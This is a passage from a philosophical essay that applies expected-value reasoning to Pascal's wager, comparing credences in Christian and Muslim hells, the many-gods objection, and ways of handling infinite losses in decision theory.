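The moral argument is a good reason to doubt eternal hell, since those who reject it must rely on a disputed view of sin or on a good that nobody can name. How far the argument lowers a sceptic's credence in eternal hell depends on how sure she is that it works.

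Suppose the original 50% for Christian damnation reflected only scripture and tradition, and she is now 90% sure that a perfect God would damn nobody for ever. The 50% drops to 5%, and her credence in the Christian hell falls from 2% to 0.2%. If she is 99% sure, it falls to 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. For it to fall to 1 in a million, she would have to be 99.995% sure. Hardly any argument in moral philosophy deserves that much confidence, and she would need to be that confident even on the assumption that Christianity is true.

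She could also treat the argument as a reason to doubt Christianity, since most churches teach the kind of hell that she thinks God would not allow. This lowers the product too, but she must not count the same argument twice. The argument also applies to Islam. Ibn Taymiyya, a Muslim theologian, argued from God's mercy that the Fire would end.

### Can the credence be zero?

Sampson asks what could justify a credence of zero, or nearly zero, in every religion with a heaven and a hell. A credence of zero is an extreme commitment. A person updates on new evidence by multiplying her old credence by a number that reflects how well the claim predicted that evidence, and zero multiplied by any number is still zero. By this rule, someone who gives hell no chance could never change her mind, even if she died and found herself there.

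Adams's moral argument supports a lower credence in hell, perhaps a much lower one, but not zero. Adams argues that a perfect God and an eternal hell contradict each other, and zero is a reasonable credence in a contradiction, such as a round square. But to reach zero, the sceptic would need to be certain of every premise, including that no hidden good could justify hell, and certain that she had made no mistake in the reasoning. Even a flawless proof would not rule out a hell made by a powerful God who is less good than his followers believe.

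Sampson's phrase "near-zero" is harder to assess, because it covers very different numbers. Credences of 1 in 5,000 and 1 in a trillion are both near zero, but the first makes the expected loss 200 million times larger. The commenter on Sampson's summary who sees no philosophical argument for hell also insists that many philosophical claims deserve extremely low credence, however many people hold them. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks popularity alone guarantees a respectable probability, but it doesn't establish how low a sceptic's credence should be.

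In *Pascal's Wager Is A Good Argument*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog imagines someone who gives Christianity a 1 in 30,000 chance of being true. The blogger thinks this is absurdly low for a view that so many of the smartest people in history have held. A reader objects that Newton also believed in alchemy. Newton's mistake shows that clever people can be badly wrong, but someone in 1700 who knew no chemistry would still have been sensible to give alchemy some chance.

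The figure of 1 in 30,000 is a credence in Christianity as a whole, not in hell. Bentham's Bulldog multiplies it by a 10% chance that believing would improve a person's eternal reward, and gets 1 in 300,000. If we instead multiply it by the earlier 50% chance that outsiders are damned for ever if Christianity is true, the credence in the exclusivist Christian hell is 1 in 60,000. That is 1,200 times smaller than 2%, but still well above the 1 in a million threshold from the earlier example of a billion miserable days. It would therefore justify the step, as long as the sceptic ignores the Muslim hell.

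## Do the Christian and Muslim hells cancel out?

If an uncommitted person finds the Christian and Muslim hells equally probable and equally bad, they cancel out as reasons to choose one religion over the other. There is usually still a reason to join one of them, because someone who joins neither risks both hells, while a Christian or a Muslim risks only one. That advantage disappears if God punishes followers of the wrong religion much more harshly than people with no religion.

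### The case for cancellation

Philosophers have refined the many-gods objection since Diderot's remark about the imam. J. L. Mackie, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pointed out that salvation might be found only among the Anabaptists, the Mormons, the Sunni Muslims or the worshippers of Odin. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, thinks the number of possible gods easily defeats Pascal's original wager, because there is "an Allah for every Christ and a Zeus for every Allah".

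Ozy Brennan makes the same objection in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*. A doubter who fears hell could follow Jesus, Muhammad or Amitabha, a Buddha whose devotees hope for rebirth in his paradise. If she chooses Christianity, she still has to pick a branch, and many branches believe that members of the others are going to hell.

The argument is strongest when it starts from the doubter's ignorance, as Pascal did. If reason cannot tell her which religion is true, she has no grounds for thinking the Christian hell more probable than the Muslim one, so she should give them the same credence. Becoming a Christian would then protect her from one hell but offend the God who sends people to the other. Since the chances and the losses are equal, her reasons for and against converting have equal weight, and she can ignore both without having to prove that hell is impossible or even very unlikely.

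Some religious hypotheses do cancel in this way. Lawrence Pasternack (2012), in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, imagines a god who requires everyone to wear purple slippers indoors. Nobody has any evidence for this god, or for an opposite god who punishes people for wearing the slippers. The chance of pleasing one god by wearing them equals the chance of offending the other, so it is reasonable to choose slippers for comfort alone.

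Yudkowsky's claim applies only to infinite rewards and punishments, which are easy to treat as all the same size. When the stakes are finite, he warns, the probabilities have to cancel exactly, because a tiny difference between them, multiplied by a vast loss, can still decide what we should do. Anyone can check by arithmetic whether finite stakes cancel.

### Three choices and two hells

Let *H* be the loss from going to hell and *k* the burden of practising a religion for a lifetime. Let *c* be the doubter's credence in exclusivist Christianity and *m* her credence in exclusivist Islam. Suppose for now that practising the true religion keeps her out of hell, that everyone outside it suffers the loss *H*, and that the two religions are equally demanding.

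A Christian then goes to hell only if Islam is true, so her expected loss is *mH* + *k*. A Muslim goes to hell only if Christianity is true, so her expected loss is *cH* + *k*. An uncommitted person avoids the burden of religious practice, *k*, but goes to hell if either religion is true, so her expected loss is (*c* + *m*)*H*.

This example uses the sceptic's earlier credences of 2% for *c* and 1% for *m*. To keep the sums easy, it treats hell as a loss of 1,000,000 units, or about 2,700 years of miserable days, and a lifetime of practice as a loss of 100.

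| | Expected loss | *c* = 2%, *m* = 1% | *c* = *m* = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | *mH* + *k* | 10,100 | 15,100 |
| Muslim | *cH* + *k* | 20,100 | 15,100 |
| Uncommitted | (*c* + *m*)*H* | 30,000 | 30,000 |

In the last column the credences are equal, and the cancellation argument is right that the doubter has no reason to prefer one religion to the other. But joining either one cuts her expected loss almost in half, so she still has a reason to join, which the argument was meant to rule out.

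It mistakenly counts the Muslim hell as a reason against becoming a Christian. If exclusivist Islam is true, an uncommitted person who has heard its message is already headed for the Fire, and becoming a Christian leaves her in the same danger. *mH* is part of her expected loss whether she becomes a Christian or stays uncommitted, so it doesn't affect her choice between the two. Becoming a Christian is the better of the two whenever *cH* is greater than *k*, however probable she thinks Islam is. Here that means a credence in Christianity above 1 in 10,000.

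Suppose two diseases are equally common, each has its own vaccine, and a patient can take only one vaccine. She has no reason to prefer either, but she would be foolish to refuse both on the grounds that they "cancel out".

Craig Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, an essay with the same title as Pasternack's, reaches this result using heaven instead of hell. His table has a god who saves only Christians and a god who saves only Muslims. It gives no reason to choose one religion over the other, but it does count against choosing neither. Duncan then considers the reply that we should add a god who saves everyone. This improves the uncommitted person's prospects, but it improves the Christian's and the Muslim's by the same amount, so hers are still worse than theirs.

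Elizabeth Jackson, in *Pascal's Wager for Christianity*, calls the conclusion that people should not be atheists or agnostics "staggering and extremely controversial". She says it holds only if some traditional religion is more probable than a world in which atheists go to heaven and theists go to hell.

The two hells can cancel as reasons for conversion only if converting to one religion makes things worse for the doubter when the other is true. Suppose that becoming a Christian would reduce her loss by *A* if Christianity is true and increase it by *B* if Islam is true. Her reasons then balance exactly when *cA* = *mB* + *k*. In the simple example, *A* is the whole of hell and *B* is zero, so only the burden of practice, *k*, counts against converting. Real doctrines can change every term in this equation.

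### When one religion is more probable

Unequal credences break the tie between the religions. If we give Christianity a 2% chance of being true and Islam 1%, a Christian's expected loss is 10,000 units lower than a Muslim's. Jackson illustrates the principle with a die and two buttons. The red button wins a prize unless the die lands on six, and the green button wins the same prize only if it does, so nobody would be indifferent between them.

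This makes it easier to argue for a particular religion. Jackson discusses the philosopher Michael Rota, who tries to show that Christianity has at least a 50% chance of being true and that, if it does, people should commit to it. She thinks a Christian needs to show only that Christianity is more probable than any other religion with as much at stake. She suspects that many Western atheists already accept this, since they think all religions are improbable but would expect Christianity to be the true one if one had to be.

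Jackson admits that this is a guess about how people think. If it is correct, a sceptic who grew up in Cairo may well feel the same way about Islam. A sceptic can still find the claims of her childhood religion more plausible after she has given it up. Once she suspects that her upbringing explains this, she should move her credences in the two religions closer together. That would bring back the tie between Christianity and Islam, but she would still have a reason to prefer either religion to having none.

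If one religion is more burdensome to practise than the other, Christianity is the better choice only when (*c* − *m*)*H* exceeds the extra burden of being a Christian. Even a slight difference in credence can outweigh a large difference in burden. If *H* is a billion units, as before, a difference of 0.001 percentage points is worth 10,000 units, ten times the 1,000 units assumed earlier for a lifetime of observance.

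This sensitivity is a problem because nobody can estimate credences so finely. Duncan doubts that people can tell with any confidence whether one very improbable god is 0.001% more probable than another. He is comparing the Christian God with a god who favours sceptics, but the doubt applies equally to Christianity and Islam. A sceptic who cannot say whether *c* or *m* is larger doesn't know which religion to choose. She can still tell that both are well above 1 in 10,000, which in the simple example is enough for her to prefer either religion to neither.

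Brennan's point about the branches of Christianity instead divides *c* into smaller parts. Suppose the 2% is spread evenly over ten branches, and if any one of them is true, members of the others go to hell. Joining one branch then protects the doubter only from that branch's hell, which has a probability of 0.2%. Her expected loss is 28,100, compared with 30,000 if she joins nothing and 20,100 if she becomes a Muslim. Islam is now the better choice even though Christianity as a whole is twice as probable.

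With 200 such branches, each would have a credence of 1 in 10,000, and the expected benefit of joining one would exactly equal the burden. Enough rival gods can therefore defeat the wager by dilution. None gives the doubter a reason against worshipping any other, but each is too improbable to justify the burden of worship. Duncan avoids this complication by assuming that his Christian god favours Christians of every kind. The real divisions fall between that assumption and complete exclusivity, since the largest branch, the Catholic Church, does not condemn all outsiders.

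### When the wrong religion is worse than none

The most serious threat to the result is that a jealous God might mind false worship more than no worship. Jackson and Rogers (2019), in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, name this objection after Homer Simpson, who worries in one episode that he may have chosen the wrong god and that "every time we go to church, we're making him madder and madder". In the vaccine example, the vaccine against one disease would then make the other disease worse.

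Suppose that, whichever religion is true, God punishes followers of the rival religion *r* times as severely as the uncommitted. A Christian's expected loss is then *rmH* + *k*, a Muslim's is *rcH* + *k*, and an uncommitted person's is still (*c* + *m*)*H*.

| | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.25 | *r* = 2 | *r* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 10,100 | 12,600 | 20,100 | 30,100 |
| Muslim | 20,100 | 25,100 | 40,100 | 60,100 |
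| Uncommitted | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |

Becoming a Christian is better than staying uncommitted as long as *rmH* + *k* is less than (*c* + *m*)*H*. Dividing both sides by *mH* gives *r* < 1 + *c*/*m* − *k*/(*mH*). The last term is only 0.01 in this example, so the limit on *r* is about 1 + *c*/*m*, or 3. For Islam the limit is about 1 + *m*/*c*, or 1.5. At *r* = 2, the doubter should therefore become a Christian if she can, but staying uncommitted is better than becoming a Muslim.

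If the credences are equal, the limit for both religions is about 2. The cancellation argument does work here, because converting would spare the doubter one whole hell if she chose correctly and add the equivalent of a second if she chose wrongly, and the two outcomes are equally likely.

The hells can also cancel if one religion's God spares the uncommitted from hell. Jackson and Rogers describe a God who annihilates atheists and agnostics but sends followers of the wrong religion to an especially painful hell. Suppose only the Muslim God does this, his hell is as bad as the Christian one, and each religion has a credence of 1.5%. Counting only the suffering, a Christian's expected loss is 15,100 and an uncommitted person's is 15,000. If both religions spared the uncommitted, joining neither would be safest.

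Strict Christianity suggests that *r* is about 1, because it treats Muslims and agnostics alike. The case for a higher value comes mainly from the Islamic doctrine of shirk, but the Qur'an does not say that Christians will fare worse than atheists, and lenient Muslims expect Christians to fare better.

A doubter who is unsure of *r* can average the values she thinks possible, because the expected loss rises in proportion to *r*. In deciding whether to become a Christian, she needs to consider only how Islam would treat her. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that God would punish a Christian five times as severely as an agnostic, and an 80% chance that he would punish them equally, her average is 1.8. This is below 3, so Christianity is still the better choice. If she raises the 20% to 50%, the average reaches 3 and Christianity no longer has an advantage.

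Jackson and Rogers doubt Homer's theology because religions share many practices, so someone who practises the wrong one still does much of what the true God wants. They compare two children whose parents invite them to a fiftieth wedding anniversary. One brings a present that isn't quite right, while the other ignores the invitation and says the parents don't exist. The first is surely the better child.

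A strict Muslim would say that the first child comes to the party and gives a speech thanking another man for being his father. That may well hurt the father more than if the child had stayed at home. The comparison supports Jackson and Rogers only if the Christian's mistake about Jesus is like a badly chosen present, which is part of what Christians and Muslims disagree about. Jackson and Rogers accept that a person who finds Homer's theology convincing may have no reason to practise any religion.

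### When outsiders can be saved

So far *c* and *m* have covered only the exclusivist versions of each religion. If outsiders can be saved, choosing the wrong religion or none is less dangerous. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2009) worked through an example in which each religion has a 10% chance of being true and nobody is certain of heaven or hell. He says he made up the figures, though not completely arbitrarily. They give the following chances of going to hell.

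| | If Christianity is true | If Islam is true | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 10% | 30% | 4% |
| Muslim | 40% | 10% | 5% |
| No religion | 60% | 60% | 12% |

With a hell of 1,000,000 units, the expected losses are 40,000 for the Christian, 50,000 for the Muslim and 120,000 for the person with no religion, before adding the burden of religious practice. Pruss includes heaven and treats both as infinite, but he ranks the three options in the same order.

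Christianity comes out ahead of Islam here, even though the two are equally probable, because Pruss expects God to be more lenient to Christians if Islam is true than to Muslims if Christianity is true. A tie would require both equal probabilities and equal prospects for each religion's followers if the other religion is true. The choice would then depend on smaller matters, Pruss says, such as how much trouble it is to be a Christian or a Muslim. He doesn't expect an exact tie in practice, because he thinks the arguments for Christianity are better.

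Pruss's assumption about leniency is doubtful. Muslim scholars have been overwhelmingly exclusivist, whereas the Catholic Church is inclusivist. Someone who gives more weight to these facts could swap the 30% and the 40%. The Muslim's overall risk would then be 4% and the Christian's 5%, so Islam would be the safer choice. The ranking of the two religions depends on a difference of ten percentage points that Pruss invented. The gap between either religion and no religion is much wider and would remain after the swap.

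Pruss also draws a strange general lesson, that wagering favours exclusivist religions over inclusivist ones. Suppose a doubter gives a strict religion a 2% chance of being true and a mild one 6%. If the strict religion is true, all outsiders go to hell, but if the mild one is true, only one outsider in ten does. Joining the strict religion leaves her with an expected loss of 6,100, and joining the mild one leaves her with 20,100. So she should join the strict religion, even though she thinks it is only a third as likely to be true, because outsiders are much more likely to go to hell if it is.

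Richard Hanania, in *Pascal's Wager as Spiritual Extortion*, finds this reasoning repugnant. He is responding to Bentham's Bulldog, who imagines that Christianity has a 10% chance of being true, Hinduism 5% and Islam 1%, and that each sends nonbelievers to hell. The chance of hell is then 6% for a Christian, 11% for a Hindu, 15% for a Muslim and 16% for everyone else, so Bentham's Bulldog recommends Christianity. Hanania objects that this treats all hells as equally bad. Hindus believe that punishment in Naraka, their hell, ends and that the soul gets another life. Christianity would then beat Hinduism even if Hinduism were more credible, because Christianity threatens people with something worse.

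Jackson and Rogers show how severity and credence combine through a fictional doubter, Peter, who gives Islam, Mormonism and Hinduism a 3% chance each and Christianity 1%. In the example, all four hells last for ever, but the Muslim and Christian hells are twice as painful as the other two. Islam ranks first because it is as probable as Mormonism and Hinduism and has a worse hell. Christianity's hell is as painful as Islam's, but Christianity ranks last because it is only a third as probable as each of the others.

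Hanania concludes that anyone who follows the wager should ignore every merciful religion and choose among "the cruelest gods", which he compares to giving in to terrorism. But disgust at this choice doesn't alone change the expected loss. A hostage's family may despise the kidnappers and still be right to pay the ransom. The usual reason for refusing is that paying encourages more kidnapping. That reason doesn't apply to a God whose rules are already fixed, but it may apply to preachers, who would have more to gain from teaching frightening doctrines if frightened people reliably converted.

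Hanania also suggests that prophets competed for followers by adding rewards and punishments until the surviving religions offered endless bliss or endless torture. Like Fenwick's debunking explanation, this weakens the evidence for hell, but hell would be just as bad if it were real. Hanania gives Christianity about a 2% chance of being true. Despite his objections, he sees nothing wrong with calling himself a Christian on the small chance that it will save him from eternal torture.

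A better answer to Pruss's lesson is that strictness also makes a religion less believable. Duncan argues that a perfect God would not exclude people from salvation because of innocent beliefs. The philosopher Philip Quinn had replied that nobody deserves salvation, so nobody can complain about not receiving it. Duncan answers with the example of a teacher who hands out Halloween sweets that no pupil has earned. If she gives them to everyone except a red-haired child, because she dislikes red hair, she has still done something wrong.

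Suppose the doubter set her 2% probability for the strict religion without considering Duncan's argument, which now persuades her to cut it to 0.2%. Her expected loss is still 6,100 if she joins the strict religion, but it falls to 2,100 if she joins the mild one. In general, the strict religion is the better bet only if it is more than a tenth as probable as the mild one, because the mild one sends one outsider in ten to hell. Wagering favours exclusivist religions when credences are fixed, but a doubter who finds exclusivism immoral has a reason to lower her credence in them.

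### What both religions ask for

Christianity and Islam agree about a good deal of conduct, and reasons to do what both require do not cancel. Jackson and Rogers list helping the poor, prayer, attending services and giving away part of one's income as examples. If an act reduces the doubter's loss under both religions, credence in each adds to the reason to do it.

Matthew 25 and Ibn Hajar both suggest that regular giving to the poor could help an outsider. If giving made hell 5% less severe for an outsider under either exclusivist religion, the doubter's expected loss of 30,000 would fall by 1,500. This reduction is 5% of (*c* + *m*)*H*, so it depends on the sum of her credences in Christianity and Islam and does not cancel out when they are equal.

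The sceptic's earlier estimate also gave credences of 2% and 1% to the inclusivist versions of the two religions. If generosity lowers her chance of hell under these versions by ten percentage points, it saves another 3,000 units. The total saving of 4,500 is smaller than the 19,900 she would gain from Christianity in the simple example, but she can get it without choosing a religion or believing anything.

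Two religions can share only so much. Pasternack notes that some religions have exclusivity clauses, which forbid acts of piety towards any other god. He cites Exodus 20, which commands "Thou shalt have no other gods before me" and forbids bowing down to idols. The Islamic prohibition of shirk has much the same effect. A doubter who goes to Mass on Sunday and the mosque on Friday may therefore break the rules of both religions. Praying to Jesus is safe only if Christianity is true, whereas feeding the hungry, and probably praying simply to the creator, is safe under either religion.

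Belief in one God is another shared requirement. The philosopher Jeff Jordan has defended what Pasternack calls an "ecumenical" wager, which recommends traditional theism over atheism without choosing between the traditional religions. Jordan excludes invented gods by considering only gods with a living tradition, because he says generations of intelligent people have examined those. Pasternack replies that the same generations thought demons caused disease, so their approval is weak evidence.

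Pasternack's reply weakens Jordan's reason for excluding purple-slipper gods, but it doesn't make such gods as probable as Christianity or Islam. Belief in God often isn't enough to avoid hell, which is a harder problem for the ecumenical wager. Such belief would help a great deal on Fazlur Rahman's reading of the Qur'an, but not under strict Christianity, which also requires faith in Christ.

### Changing other people's religion

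In the altruistic version of the wager, the effect of a conversion depends on what the convert believed before. With the original credences of 2% and 1%, and no extra penalty for belonging to the wrong religion, persuading an uncommitted person to become a Christian reduces her expected loss by 19,900 units. Persuading a Muslim to become a Christian reduces it by only 10,000, because she gains protection against the Christian hell but loses it against the Muslim one. Persuading a Christian to become a Muslim increases her expected loss by 10,000.

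If the credences are equal, converting someone from one religion to the other achieves nothing. This is the only choice for which the cancellation argument works whatever the value of *r*, because the convert faces one of the two hells and bears the burden of religious practice both before and after converting.

Sampson proposes that people who take hell seriously should give the most money to the most probable religion, which implies that other religions get some too. Suppose a donor can pay for 30 conversions and funds 20 to Christianity and 10 to Islam, in proportion to her credences. If the converts were all uncommitted, she prevents an expected loss of 497,000 units. If they all came from the other religion, the Muslim missionaries undo half of what the Christian ones achieve, and she prevents only 100,000. Spending everything on Christian missions would prevent 597,000 in the first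 case and 300,000 in the second. Splitting the money makes sense only if each additional dollar spent on Christian missions achieves less than the one before.

Leaving a religion may also be worse than never having belonged to it. Pruss says that Islam accepts the possibility of salvation for Christians, but that this may not apply to former Muslims. The Second Vatican Council similarly warned people who knowingly abandon the Catholic Church. Suppose that God punishes someone who has left the true religion *q* times as severely as other outsiders. Converting a Muslim to Christianity then lowers her expected loss only if *q* is less than *c*/*m*, which is 2 in the running example. If *q* is 2, converting leaves her expected loss unchanged, and if *q* is 3, it raises her expected loss from 20,100 to 30,100.

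A missionary's visit can also harm the people who turn him down, by removing the excuse that they never heard the message. Suppose he preaches Christianity to 100 people who know nothing about it, and five accept. If God damns even those who have never heard of Jesus (the strict doctrine), the missionary has saved five people. If God would have excused all 100 for their ignorance but condemns anyone who hears and refuses (the inclusivist doctrine), the missionary has sent the other 95 to hell. The visit reduces the expected number in hell only if the strict doctrine is more than 19 times as probable as the inclusivist one.

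That assumes every refusal is blameworthy, which is harsher than most inclusivists would accept. If God blames only one refusal in ten, the strict doctrine needs to be only 1.9 times as probable as inclusivism for the missionary to save as many people as he sends to hell. The sceptic earlier gave the two doctrines equal credence, so she should still expect him to send more people to hell than he saves.

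## What changes if the loss is infinite?

If hell lasts for ever, the loss may be infinite. Any positive probability multiplied by an infinite loss is infinite, so the Christian, the Muslim and the uncommitted person all have the same expected loss, which seems to give no reason to choose among their positions. Philosophers have found several ways to break this tie. When the hells are equally bad and the credences are ordinary numbers, each of these methods makes joining either religion safer than joining neither, as it is when the loss is finite.

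### Why every option comes out equal

Infinity multiplied by any positive number is still infinity, and so is infinity plus any finite number. The table applies these rules to the earlier example, with credences of 2% in exclusivist Christianity and 1% in exclusivist Islam, and a burden of 100 units for practising a religion. The last column also includes heaven as an infinite gain, and counts losses as negative.

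| | Expected loss, hell only | Expected gain, heaven and hell |
|---|---|---|
| Christian | 1% × ∞ + 100 = ∞ | 2% × ∞ − 1% × ∞ − 100: undefined |
| Muslim | 2% × ∞ + 100 = ∞ | 1% × ∞ − 2% × ∞ − 100: undefined |
| Uncommitted | 3% × ∞ = ∞ | −3% × ∞ = −∞ |

The tie in the middle column would remain even if Christianity were a thousand times as probable as Islam, because an infinite loss multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite. The tie therefore doesn't show that the reasons on each side are equally strong. The number of victims makes no difference either, so by this arithmetic the trillions of people Sampson worries about going to hell would lose no more than one person would.

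The last column is worse, because infinity minus infinity has no single answer. Taking the even numbers away from the whole numbers leaves infinitely many, but taking away every number above ten leaves only a handful. The uncommitted person seems to do worst, since she has infinite losses and no infinite gains. Jackson and Rogers note that a table like this one seems to count against atheism. However, Hájek and Jackson point out about a similar case in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* that no inequality holds when one side is undefined. The uncommitted person's −∞ is therefore not lower than the Christian's undefined total, and the doubter can't decide by choosing the best expected outcome.

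### Hájek's coin toss

Infinite value causes problems for Pascal's argument even with one god and no hell. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, grants Pascal all his premises and argues that the conclusion still does not follow. Suppose you toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. This halves your chance of heaven, but half of infinity is infinity, so the expected value is the same as if you had wagered outright. The same is true if you wager only if you roll a six, or only if you win a lottery. Decision theorists call these plans mixed strategies, because they leave the choice between two acts to chance.

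Hájek then extends the argument to everything a person might do. Someone who ignores the wager and goes for a beer may still come to believe in God one day, and so may someone who worships the devil. As long as that chance is above zero, the act has infinite expected value. Pascal wanted an argument that worked however small the probability of God's existence was, and he got one because any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite, but this also makes every act equally good.

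The argument can be reversed for hell. A step that removed every chance of damnation would beat everything else, because its expected loss would be finite, but no such step exists. A convert to Christianity may be wrong about Islam, or may lose her faith before she dies. Some chance of hell remains whatever she does, so her expected loss is always infinite.

One response is to ban infinite values from decision theory. Standard versions already exclude them through an axiom called continuity. Suppose someone prefers salvation to a dollar and a dollar to nothing. The axiom requires that some chance of salvation be exactly as good to her as the dollar. If salvation is infinitely valuable, no such chance exists, because any chance above zero is worth more than a dollar and a zero chance is worth less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* reports that Hájek doesn't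 think rational preferences have to be continuous. A ban also doesn't help a doubter who thinks endless suffering is possible and wants to know how to compare two chances of it.

The difficulty extends beyond religion. In *A stranger priority*, Carlsmith argues that infinities cause a variety of problems for ethics, and that these problems challenge some of the intuitions behind longtermism. A longtermist who rejects the hell argument only because infinities break expected value may therefore face a similar problem with their own view.

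### Two lottery tickets

Sampson offers a choice between two lottery tickets. One gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of infinite bliss and the other a 1 in 3 chance. Both have infinite expected value, but nobody would be indifferent between them. He concludes that when the payoffs are equal, we should choose the more probable one.

Jackson and Rogers use a more extreme pair, in which one heaven has a probability of 0.000001 and the other 0.999999, with annihilation as the alternative. They also compare an eternity of moderate happiness with an eternity of ecstasy. Ordinary arithmetic gives both eternities the same value, though anyone would choose the ecstasy. These cases show that the tie is a defect in the arithmetic, because we clearly prefer some infinite goods to others.

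The matching rule for hell is to choose the option with the lowest chance of damnation. In the running example, the chances are 1% for the Christian, 2% for the Muslim and 3% for the uncommitted person, so the doubter should become a Christian. If the credences are 1.5% each, the two religions tie and both are still better than neither. The rule also removes the coin-toss problem, because tossing a coin between becoming a Christian and staying uncommitted leaves her with a 2% chance of hell, compared with 1% if she becomes a Christian.

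The philosopher George Schlesinger had proposed much the same rule in 1994 for breaking ties between infinite expectations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roy Sorensen objected that it was ad hoc. The rule gives the right answer about the tickets, but it doesn't follow from the principle of maximising expected value, so someone who accepts that principle needs a further reason to accept the rule.

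The rule also covers only equal payoffs. Jackson acknowledges in *Pragmatic Arguments for Theism* that comparing infinities gets complicated when other things are not equal. Suppose one religion would give the doubter a 10% chance of heaven and a 5% chance of hell, and another would give her 2% and 1%. The first gives her a better chance of heaven but also a greater risk of hell. The lottery tickets don't help her choose, because neither carries a risk of loss.

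### Relative utilities

Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, gives the two-ticket rule a firmer basis. He does not ask how good an outcome is in absolute terms. He asks how good it is relative to another outcome, measured from a common baseline. When the values are finite, the relative utility of *A* compared with *B*, from baseline *Z*, is

(*U*(*A*) − *U*(*Z*)) / (*U*(*B*) − *U*(*Z*)).

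If *A* is halfway from *Z* to *B*, the answer is one half. When some values are infinite, we cannot do the division, but we can still find the answer from a person's preferences between gambles.

If eternal hell is the baseline and *B* is a life without hell or religious duties, hell scores 0 and *B* scores 1. A lifetime of religious practice without hell also scores 1, as long as the doubter would accept any finite burden to avoid even a small extra chance of hell. The expected score of each option is then the probability of escaping hell, which is 0.99 for the Christian, 0.98 for the Muslim and 0.97 for the uncommitted person. The two-ticket rule is therefore a case of maximising expected value, which answers Sorensen's complaint.

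Relative utilities can also handle hells of unequal severity. If the doubter is indifferent between a certain but mild eternal hell and a gamble with a 50% chance of a terrible one and a 50% chance of none, the mild hell counts as half as bad as the terrible one. A rule based only on the chance of hell would treat the two hells as equally bad.

Bartha also uses relative utilities to respond to the many-gods objection, with extra conditions on which credences are acceptable. Comparing the Christian and Muslim hells does not require those conditions.

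### Infinite numbers of different sizes

Another repair replaces ∞ with infinite numbers that change under ordinary arithmetic. Hájek uses the surreal numbers, devised by the mathematician John Conway. Each surreal number is built from two sets of earlier numbers, and lies above every member of the lower set and below every member of the upper set. Putting 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on in the lower set and nothing in the upper set produces ω (omega), which is larger than every whole number. ω − 1 is smaller than ω, ω/2 is smaller still, and all three are infinite. The hyperreal numbers, from a branch of mathematics called non-standard analysis, would work equally well here.

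If hell is a loss of ω units, we can replace *H* with ω in the finite calculation. The Christian's expected loss is then 0.01ω + 100, the Muslim's is 0.02ω + 100 and the uncommitted person's is 0.03ω. All three are still infinite but no longer equal.

Pruss recommends using these numbers to handle the problem of infinity minus infinity. If heaven is a gain of ω, the Christian's expected gain is 0.02ω − 0.01ω − 100, or 0.01ω − 100. The Muslim's is −0.01ω − 100 and the uncommitted person's is −0.03ω. Every total is defined, and the ranking is the same as before.

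The disadvantage is that somebody has to choose the numbers. Neither the Bible nor the Qur'an specifies whether hell is a loss of ω, 2ω or ω². If the Christian hell is ω and the Muslim one is ω², the Muslim hell is infinitely worse, and the doubter should become a Muslim even if she thinks Christianity is a million times as probable. In *Infinity in Pascal's Wager*, Oppy (2018) objects to such number systems in general because the result depends on the exact values and he sees no reason to prefer one assignment to another.

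### Adding up the years

One can also avoid infinite numbers by comparing the options over a limited time and then extending it. Suppose each day in hell is a loss of one unit, so a year is a loss of 365. Over *T* years, the Christian's expected loss is 3.65*T* + 100, where 3.65*T* is 1% of 365*T*. The Muslim's is 7.3*T* + 100 and the uncommitted person's is 10.95*T*.

| Years in hell (*T*) | Christian | Muslim | Uncommitted |
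|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 137 | 173 | 110 |
| 20 | 173 | 246 | 219 |
| 1,000 | 3,750 | 7,400 | 10,950 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,650,100 | 7,300,100 | 10,950,000 |

At first the uncommitted person does best, because she avoids the burden of religious practice. The Christian overtakes her after about 14 years and the Muslim after about 27. After that, the order never changes, and the losses approach a ratio of 1 to 2 to 3.

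Hájek describes two ways to turn this into a rule. The philosopher Peter Vallentyne compares running totals and counts one option as better than another if its total stays ahead from some moment onwards. Economists often use the long-run average, which here is a loss of 3.65 units a year for the Christian, 7.3 for the Muslim and 10.95 for the uncommitted person. Jackson and Rogers use the ratio that the options approach as time grows.

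For their doubter, Peter, the view with the best expected value depends on the length of time considered. He gives atheism a credence of 50%, and also considers a view based on Plato with an afterlife of 10,000 years and a form of Buddhism with one of 100 trillion years. Atheism has the best expected value over the first 100 years. The Platonic view and Buddhism tie for the lead at 10,000 years, and Buddhism leads alone at 100 trillion. After that, the finite afterlives become negligible and Islam takes the lead permanently, although Peter's credence in it is only 3%.

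However long it lasts, a hell that ends therefore carries no weight against an endless one. If the doubter were sure that Ibn Taymiyya was right and the Muslim Fire ends, any ordinary credence in an endless Christian hell would outweigh the Fire. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that the Fire ends, only a fifth of her 1% credence in exclusivist Islam counts. The dispute over whether the Fire ends then matters more to her choice than almost anything else about Islam.

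The method needs suffering to follow some pattern. If a hell alternates between agony and relief, Jackson and Rogers take the average over one cycle, but they accept that they cannot generally rank an afterlife with no pattern. They also assume that a finite being can suffer only a finite amount in any one moment. Without that limit, they warn, the stakes under one worldview could be so much larger than under the others that it would outweigh them even at a tiny credence. For example, if a hell's torments grew every year without limit, its total suffering to date would eventually exceed that of any hell with constant pain.

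Some people care less about the distant future than about the present, and this can make an eternal loss finite. Suppose the doubter gives each year 1% less weight than the year before. An eternal hell that began today would then count as about 36,500 units. Jackson and Rogers suggest that people who discount gradually still face infinite consequences, but at a constant rate like this one the loss is finite. The doubter still has a reason to act, because becoming a Christian would save her an expected 730 units, or about 490 if she has forty years left to live, compared with a burden of 100.

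### Hájek's dilemma

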